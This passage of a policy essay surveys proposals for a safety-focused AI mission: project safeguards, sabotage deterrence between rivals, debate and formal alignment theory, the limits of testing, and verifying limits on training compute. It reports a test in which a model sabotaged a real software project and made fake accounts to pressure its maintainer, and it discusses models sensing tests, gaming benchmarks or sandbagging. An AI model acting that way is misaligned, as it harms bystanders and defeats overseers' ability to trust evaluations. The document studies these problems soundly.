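1. Engineers may notice a danger that leaders hear about too late. The project would require reports at fixed intervals, after each large increase in compute and whenever a model showed a listed ability. It would also have an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative.
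2. A training run may continue out of sheer momentum after someone has seen a warning sign. Any member of the technical staff could therefore halt it, as workers on a Toyota production line can, with more senior approval needed for longer pauses. The person who carries out the order would have no contact with the model, so that it couldn't talk them out of it.
3. People who want the project to succeed may end up judging whether it is safe. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each large step, with legal power from Congress to refuse. The Manhattan Project had a panel of four physicists, but it could only advise.
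4. A safety method may look effective while hiding a deeper fault, and those who manage a risk may understate it. An audit team would look for holes in the methods, while a separate team would do nothing but estimate the chance of catastrophe.
5. The project may race against a rival who isn't there, or meet a crisis without a plan. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. A separate intelligence division, with no stake in building faster, would track China and prepare for events such as a threat of war, the theft of a model or a coup by people inside the project.
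6. The US and China may both want to stop but be unable to trust each other. A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance, including chips that refuse forbidden work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate of 18 months for convincing prototypes.
7. AI may speed up research until humans can't review it. If work went 30 times faster, human checking might take at least 30 times as many hours, so the project would set a hard limit on the speed-up and list in advance the safety research it wanted AI to do.

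The second and third safeguards would probably stop the project for long periods. Before each new stage, the technical teams would have to show the board good evidence that going ahead was safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to do this for models much more advanced than today's. Long pauses are sensible for a safety project, but a government that started the project to win a race would find them hard to accept. The board's refusal would matter most when a rival was close, but the board would also be under the most pressure to approve the next stage then.

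### Would rivals sabotage it?

The main objection is that rivals would not sit and watch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would see an American AGI project as a bid for dominance and try to disable it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes like this:

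1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower every other country, perhaps including the nuclear powers.
2. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would still be in danger. A racing government might accept a double-digit chance of that. Before the first atomic test, by comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million.
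3. Rivals would therefore lose whether the project succeeded or failed, and would have reason to stop it.
4. They could do so. They could start with spying, move on to secretly spoiling training runs, then openly attack power and cooling systems through their computers, and in the end bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.
5. The builder couldn't prevent this. No defence stops hypersonic missiles aimed at a building above ground. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.
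6. Knowing all this, no country would try for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers and could delay superintelligence without a treaty. To keep it stable, governments would state in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

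A little arithmetic makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose a rival thinks the project has a chance *p* of ending in disaster for it, at a loss of *L*. Sabotage would prevent the disaster with probability *s*, but would cost *K* in retaliation and risk of war. The rival gains by attacking if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *K*.

With *p* at 10% and *s* at 50%, an attack is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 20 times as bad as the retaliation. Anyone who takes the first two steps seriously will think the disaster is that much worse, at least when the attack is a quiet form of sabotage. So a rival could have good reason to attack even if it thought the project would probably fail.

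Deterrence also requires the rival to know when to act. A huge data centre is easy to see, and everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. It is much harder to see what the chips are doing, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm running in a building that had served chatbots for years. A government watching AI research would have to guess which month was the last safe one to attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Inspections could help, but the country being inspected would have to allow them.

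Sabotage also has to work for long enough. Harris and Harris credit Hendrycks with the point that a model can survive the destruction of a data centre, because its weights are easy to preserve elsewhere. The attack would delay the rival, and the attacker would have to keep repeating it. Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps hide the attack. But a builder who blames a software bug will try again, having learned nothing about the rival's threats. Open attacks would make the threat clear, but at a much higher risk of war.

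The argument therefore supports the claim that a declared race is dangerous better than it supports the claim that fear of sabotage would keep the peace. Aschenbrenner also accepts the danger. In a footnote, he predicts a strong incentive to disable an enemy's clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead.

Harris and Harris, who support a public project, reply that sabotage is just as likely if private companies build superintelligence, and that a government could at least defend them. That is a fair point, but a government that announces a race for dominance raises a rival's estimate of *p*, and one that sabotages China first, as they recommend, invites a response. Aschenbrenner, another supporter, proposes offering a deal, but only after the US has clearly won, so the offer does little to reduce the danger before then.

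Forethought tries to make losing less bad for China. China could join the project, or it could receive a share of the profits, access to AI services and a promise that members wouldn't use AI against its sovereignty. In return, it would have to stop training frontier models and rely on that promise. If it refused, it would be excluded from all trade in AI. Chinese leaders might well see this as the same bid for dominance on better terms. MAGIC addresses this concern best because China would help run it, but Hendrycks and colleagues think any treaty would be ineffective without a way to detect violations.

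### Who would control the project?

If no one steals or sabotages the AI and it does what its operators want, a handful of people would have more power than any government has had. Harris and Harris point out that these people could include a political appointee on a four-year term, whom nobody chose with such power in mind. Past rulers have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and AI could replace many of them. It might also replace the workers whose taxes give a state some reason to look after its people.

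The problem remains if AI is left to companies. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current staff disagreed. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project would turn into a world government. That would be a reason to want a government in charge rather than a company, and preferably several democratic governments.

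Harris and Harris would model control of a national project on the nuclear chain of command. Several people would have to approve any major decision, and once the AI became very persuasive, nobody could question it alone. The overseers would talk to researchers directly, not only to their managers. These safeguards have to be in place early, because the people they are meant to restrain could later use the AI to get around them. They also conflict with security, which requires that few people know what the project is doing.

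Forethought's checks are stronger in one respect, because foreign governments hold some of them and an American president can't dismiss those governments. Its draft treaty would also allow limits on the AI's instructions to prevent it from being loyal to a single country or person. Those limits would work only as well as the methods for aligning the AI, and someone would have to verify that nobody had trained a secret loyalty into it. The treaty is also temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and by then the US might need the other founders' chips, money and consent much less.

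## The case for more theory

The safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need a kind of evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. Companies now rely mostly on tests, in which they give a model thousands of tasks, some of them traps, and watch for misbehaviour. Some researchers think no number of tests will be enough. They want a mission to pay people to work out what alignment requires, and why a given training method should achieve it, before anyone builds a system too capable to test safely.

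### What tests can't rule out

Tests only sample a model's behaviour. If a model passes *n* tests without a failure, statisticians ask how high its failure rate *p* could be before such a clean record became a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If people used it a billion times, it could still fail 300,000 times. That might be tolerable if the failures were bad recipes, but not if they were attempts to escape from a data centre. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, and even then the tests have to be a fair sample of the inputs the model will get in use.

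Tests stop being a fair sample of a model's behaviour if the model notices it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's safety case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that this "evaluation awareness" might have weakened the results. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment tests had missed. METR still thought the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence a company can't have before it releases a model.

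In a more alarming test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

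The institute's staff replayed the scenario for its own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

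Nobody can test a model before it exists, and existing models are getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but to reach that view it needed evidence beyond the tests, including past trends and some information from Anthropic.

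### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempts to build a full safety case out of this kind of evidence. One of the eight linked claims in its section on misalignment is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It treats some of these kinds of evidence as fairly weak on their own.

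Several pieces of weak evidence can together be strong if each would fail for a different reason. Suppose three checks each miss a misaligned model one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if they fail in the same cases, because the model can tell when it is being tested, all three still miss it one time in ten. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that such evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

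Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

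The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Current methods can find misbehaviour, and they can support a low estimate of risk for a model that is too limited to do much damage. Reassurance based on those limits weakens as models become more capable. Current methods can't yet support a low estimate for a model capable of causing a catastrophe, which is the kind a safety board would worry about most.

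### A definition, a guarantee and its assumptions

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, wants AI safety to follow cryptography's example. People once called a cipher secure if nobody had broken it. In the 1980s cryptographers wrote down a definition of security. Under it, an eavesdropper who knows that a message is one of two texts, and sees only the encrypted version, shouldn't be able to guess which one much more reliably than by tossing a coin. Cryptographers could then prove that a cipher met the definition, as long as a certain mathematical problem was hard to solve. Unlike testing, such a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

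Debate is one attempt at something similar for AI. Geoffrey Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Two AIs argue, a human judges who won, and training rewards the winner. It is a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

A simple case shows how it works. Suppose one AI, the reporter, has gone through 1,048,576 records of another model's actions and states that 312 of them broke the rules. The judge can assess any one record but can't read a million. Call the report correct if exactly 312 records break the rules. That is the definition. A second AI, the challenger, then tries to prove the report wrong:

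1. The reporter splits the records into two halves and gives a count for each, say 200 and 112. The two counts must add up to 312.
2. The challenger picks the half whose count it disputes.
3. They do the same with that half, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, twenty splits leave a single record.
4. The judge reads it. If the reporter's count for that record (0 or 1) is wrong, the challenger wins. Otherwise the reporter wins.

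If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. The challenger can follow the error down to one record and win. If the total is right, a truthful reporter never has to give a wrong count and can't lose. This guarantees that the reporter does best by telling the truth, and the judge only has to check twenty sums and read one record. If the reporter had miscounted a single record, a judge who read 1,000 records at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

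Irving and colleagues proved a much more general version. A judge with limited time and one adviser can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. With two perfectly skilled advisers arguing against each other, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

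The guarantee for the 312 records depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The definition covers the harm | Two records that look harmless separately could be two halves of one attack |
| The judge can assess a single record | The record may be too technical, or a model may have written it to mislead |
| The challenger can find the wrong half | It may know the total is wrong but not where the error is |
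| The two AIs really compete | They may do better by working together against the judge |
| Training produces the best strategy | The best strategy may exist without training ever reaching it |
| Honesty in debates carries over to other work | The model may behave differently on long tasks in the outside world |

Writing the assumptions down gives experimenters better questions. For example, if a judge is right about 99% of records, a dishonest reporter would choose to lie about one of the other 1%. So experimenters have to measure the judge's errors on records that an opponent picked, not just on random ones.

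The third assumption has given theorists particular trouble. If a challenger knew that the reporter had miscounted one record but had to guess at each step which half of the remaining records contained it, it would find the record with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million, which is no better than picking a record at random. An AI could avoid guessing by reading all the records, but in a long technical argument there may be no practical way to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which the honest side needs only about as much computing as its opponent. The proof also assumes, roughly, that slight errors about the parts don't change the answer to the whole.

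### Resolution

Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK institute, has since co-founded a non-profit called Resolution to do this kind of work on a larger scale. Its other founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics, and colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, Murfet's research group.

Resolution's launch post opens with the heading "Alignment is not on track", but the founders write only that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time for superintelligence, which they say could arrive in the next few years. They are more definite about the companies' experimental programmes, which they think are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before training a superintelligence, that things will go well. In its review, METR found the evidence inadequate even for much weaker models, which supports this narrower claim.

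Resolution wants reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well where nobody can easily control it. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore plans to make assumptions about training, prove what follows from them, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. Even a successful proof may not show how much training is enough, so a company could use the right method and still stop training too early.

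The founders admit that each of their research bets could fail, but hope that partial successes will fit together. Timaeus, for instance, uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how networks change during training. This research might show when to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for, and debate could supply that goal. If researchers in separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months, they would have few chances to find such combinations before superintelligence arrived.

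Resolution also proposes automating much of the research. AI agents can already run large numbers of experiments, but it is hard to tell real progress from results that only look good. Resolution argues that theory should help, because researchers can check a result against a proof as well as an experiment. It describes a proof as "worth a thousand experiments". But it cautions that automation may not work in time, because some mistakes are very hard to catch in research that depends on judgement.

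In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much compute the work needs. Confirming the grant took six weeks from the first conversation. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models, and chips for small and medium experiments, but not for large training runs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

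The grant is about 0.1% of what a year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak would cost now. If the early work succeeds, Resolution is preparing to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million, which would still be around 1% of that cost. If theory is what is in short supply, a mission could begin with a tiny fraction of the budget that the historical comparison suggests.

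A theory group would also need the freedom to report bad news. Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly because it might find only obstacles, and its founders write that in that case "We might need to yell". A group inside a government project to win a race would find it about as hard to speak out as one inside a company.

### Public money for theory

The British government already funds some of this research through the Alignment Project, which Irving's team at the institute ran. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and now has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants.

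UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers how to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. It includes work in information theory, cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, though not all of the work is theoretical. The institute deliberately chose areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to AI. They are asking, among other things, what designers should make an AI system remember or forget, a choice nobody has with human employees. At Stanford, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the procedure that adjusts a network during training. With today's procedures, it is hard to predict which of many possible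 solutions a network will reach. With theirs, the solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned ones.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, also has a grant. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

Grants are a cheap way to bring in people who have never worked on AI safety, since an economist can take one without leaving Yale. They don't provide the daily contact between fields that Resolution considers essential, but a public mission could pay for both.

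### When AI can prove the theorems

AI has weakened what was a good objection to relying on theory, that it is traditionally slow and might not arrive in time. Resolution's launch post cites the disproof of a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made about distances between points in the plane, and AI mathematics has gone much further since then. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computational complexity, the field that debate theory draws on. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November.

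If researchers can state a safety question as a precise conjecture, AI may be able to settle it quickly and cheaply. They wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. If a misaligned model ran experiments instead, it could spoil them without its developers noticing.

But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written. It would accept the guarantee for the 312 records even if two innocent-looking records together made up one attack, because the definition doesn't cover combinations. Cryptographers' definitions of security similarly left out timing, and attackers found that they could work out secret keys from how long a computer took over its calculations. Automation leaves people to find such errors in the definitions, and an AI that wanted to mislead them would have good reason to introduce one.

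Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI doesn't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. The famous problems were also already well defined. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove for more than 160 years. Few questions in alignment are this well defined. The main exceptions come from work on heuristic arguments, which aims to use a network's internal structure, instead of samples, to estimate how the network will behave, including how often it will fail in rare cases. That work has already produced conjectures in complexity theory that an AI could try to prove.

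In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A safety guarantee is a partial exception, because a correct one is useful even if nobody can follow the proof. Engineers would still need to understand enough to judge whether the guarantee's assumptions hold for a real model, and what to change if they don't.

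Making proofs easier to produce should help with definitions too. Theorists often discover that a definition is bad when they find that it implies something absurd, or when they prove that no system could satisfy it. RESI predicts that impossibility results will show where a problem needs restating. An AI could look for such results as soon as someone proposes a definition, so researchers could discard bad definitions much faster, though thinking of new ones would still be slow.

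### The case for experiments first

Researchers who put experiments first think the field lacks basic facts. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether their models merely learned to game them during training. Cotra wants far more concrete evidence before anyone tries to write safety standards. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, test them in many different ways, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so that rival companies could copy methods that worked and outside scientists could check the conclusions.

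Experiments also have a better record than theory. A test with only 43 runs revealed what Mythos 5 would do to a stranger's software project. Resolution acknowledges that no existing theory non-profit has yet changed how companies train frontier models. It also acknowledges that its proofs will be about simplified cases, so even a formal proof will need experiments to support it.

How far trial and error can go depends on how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Hubinger uses a chart by a colleague, Chris Olah, that ranks how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the unsolved P versus NP problem in between. Engineers built steam engines for about a century before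 anyone worked out the theory of heat behind them. If alignment is like that, companies can succeed by experiment and the theory can come later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He writes that the company looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If the problems go well beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

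Steam boilers exploded often in that first century, and engineers learned from the wreckage. People can survive and study the failures of today's models in the same way, but this approach suits a superintelligence much less, because its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. That is a reason to start on the theory now, while it is still safe to run experiments that show which of its assumptions are wrong.

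The two kinds of work compete for people more than for chips, since Resolution plans no large training runs. Resolution offers much higher pay than universities and other non-profits, but it can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

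## The case for governance research before it is needed

Even a proven alignment method protects people only if every developer uses it. Somebody has to write a rule requiring its use, check that companies and rival countries follow the rule, and decide what to do if they don't. Governance research is the study of how to do this. Its supporters want it done early because inspection tools, workable laws and expert staff take years to develop, and the need for them could become obvious within days.

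A scare can create political will very quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and fairly fast. But verifying an agreement also requires working tools, such as sensors, and those take time to develop. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, while governments have focused closely on large-scale AI only since 2023.

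AI also keeps changing while governments prepare. A new agency might take three years to hire its staff and equip its labs. If the length of the tasks that models can manage keeps doubling at its present rate, it will double ten times in that period, and models will be able to handle tasks a thousand times as long by the time the agency opens.

### Kinds of governance research

The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the field into problem-clarifying, option-identifying and prescriptive work. A limit on the size of training runs would require all three kinds of work.

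Problem-clarifying research would examine how much compute a dangerous model needs, who owns that much, and how the public and officials see the risk. Option-identifying research covers who could act and what powers they have. For instance, a chip maker can refuse a sale, and a state can license a data centre. Prescriptive research turns the findings into proposals a government could adopt, such as a draft treaty or a licensing law.

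The review found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals. That gap has probably narrowed, since many detailed proposals for checking compliance appeared in 2025 and 2026.

### Four scenarios and 400 questions

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 questions that they think researchers should answer. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and believe superintelligence built in the near future would probably cause human extinction. They group most of the questions under four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and rate the risks of each. In their table, "lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

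| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
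| Threat of Sabotage | Countries keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who favour the first scenario, made the ratings themselves. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of a halt, but the low ratings seem to apply to a halt that works. A treaty that half the world ignored would score much worse.

An Off Switch would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed for a worldwide halt, and building one wouldn't commit anyone to using it. Barnett and Scher ask how to persuade governments to build it, which they consider the hardest part. They also ask which components need years of work and which could wait, because a plan that leaves the slow parts until last will fail. Another question is how long a country would need to build a secret data centre or chip factory. They call this the breakout time, and inspectors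 would have to discover a violation before it runs out.

Some advocates of early governance research want to know how a national project could measure America's lead in AI. Without a good estimate, the project can't tell how long it could safely pause. Measurement is hard because a developer, or the model itself, might deliberately lower the model's test scores. These advocates also want a list of safety research prepared before AI can do it, because human experts will be busy and rushed by then. Above all, they ask how the project would discover that its own strategy was too dangerous.

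Under Light-Touch, the government needs assurance that the model a company sells is the one that was tested, because otherwise the tests are worthless. Companies need to know whether antitrust law allows them to share safety research or agree to slow down.

The sabotage scenario raises the unusual question of how strong security should be. It has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to see what is going on and interfere. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can keep working, since each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair. If the attackers ran out of methods, the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain anyone.

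Much of this research would be useful in several scenarios. For example, a government needs to know where the world's chips are whether it wants to halt AI, win a race or sabotage a rival. So it makes sense to fund much of the research before choosing between the scenarios, even if one doesn't accept Barnett and Scher's forecast.

### Can anyone check a limit on training?

One group of questions concerns where the world's AI chips are and how governments could monitor them. Much of the later research has focused on these questions because the answers may determine whether agreements are possible, since few governments would hold back their own AI based only on a rival's promise.

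Chips are the obvious thing to check. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make and ship. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A treaty could therefore limit the number of operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a limit to delay superintelligence.

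Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into tracking new chips, watching known chips and finding hidden ones.

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They could later check that it is still there by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as novel but rates it highly. It suggests using export controls to try out such checks, which would help against smuggling now and with treaties later.

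**Known chips.** Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. Combining several of the methods that researchers propose would give a system like this:

1. The operator declares each job, including its code, its data and the model it produced. It does so in a protected form, so that inspectors can check the rules without reading everything.
2. A device on the network cables records a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic in and out. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this idea.
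3. Inspectors pick pieces of the declared work at random and run them again on a small cluster that both sides have secured. The results should match.
4. Power meters show roughly how much computing the site did in total. The declared jobs should add up to that amount.

The third step needs surprisingly little work. If an operator falsified 1% of the pieces, the chance that 300 random checks would find at least one is

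1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

That assumes inspectors can recognise a false piece. Even an honest rerun of an AI job can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow for small mismatches, and a cheat could try to stay within that margin.

Re-running declared work also can't reveal a job that nobody declared, which is why the power meters matter, but they may not be precise enough. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If the meters at a site with 100,000 such chips were accurate to 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days. Researchers have begun to test finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip as evidence, and its recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving customers.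 However, it covers only one type of chip on a test bench, where conditions are very different from those in a data centre with a hostile operator.

Meters inside the chips could be more exact, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them the most technically ambitious form of monitoring. A country would also have to trust that its rival had not built a back door into the design. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need no new technology, but they work only if someone involved reveals the violation or lies about it unconvincingly. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance, but that cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

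None of this helps if a country has a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The size of the sites they have to find depends on the limit they are enforcing. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, strict limits on training, such as those of MAGIC and Forethought, range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Dividing a limit by the combined speed of a hidden site's chips gives the time the site would need to break it.

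| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of electricity use, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts, with large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hotel or hospital | 1 month | 80 years |
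| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

The higher limit mainly requires inspectors to find sites with around 100,000 chips, which is a reasonable task, but the lower one would require them to identify a site that looks like a hotel. The search gets harder every year because the limit has to come down as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two parts do. Their figure of 10,000 chips for reliable satellite detection comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

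The existing stock of chips is already a problem because many are unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres shows where only 15% are. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million unexplained. If those were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could reach even 10²⁷ operations in a month. They would need about as much electricity as a large power station produces, so anyone hiding them would have to spread them over many sites.

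If inspectors track every new chip, they have to find the older, unrecorded ones only once. Every month of unrecorded sales adds to the number they would have to find, which is a strong argument for starting a register now, whatever rules come later.

A register wouldn't catch everything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could invent better algorithms on a small secret cluster, then use its inspected data centres for the work that needs more computing power. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in large training runs, or scan people's requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. Many companies already scan for prohibited uses and could easily add another, but it would be hard to convince a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything. Powerful AI could also help countries cheat, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements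 About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand it.

Some of the research still needed isn't technical. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how the US and China would check each other's inspections, or what should happen after someone breaks the rules. The online draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes monitoring equipment for rivals who don't trust each other's hardware. A commenter objected that a government and its companies could still work together to hide whole data centres. The author agreed, and thought the solutions would be more political than technological.

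### Preparing without choosing the rules

Most governments haven't decided whether they want strict limits at all. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think they should prepare for that decision and postpone it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or which rules would suit it.
3. Because it will matter for national security, governments will have to oversee it eventually.
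4. They will need years to become capable of doing that well.

Strict rules written today would probably be wrong, and a government with no expertise would write bad ones in a panic. So governments should collect information, hire people and create flexible legal powers now. Winter and Bullock call this approach radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. They think even a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify the money. But that reasoning would justify almost any harmless measure, so it doesn't help much with choosing between them. Experts are also scarce, however large the budget is.

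The measures are modest. One is to revive a proposed federal reporting rule that the government dropped after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Other measures would protect employees who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken, give the government's AI testing centre a legal basis, and create a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency.

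Proponents of flexible definitions cite California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new law to correct the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

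### Could governments misuse these powers?

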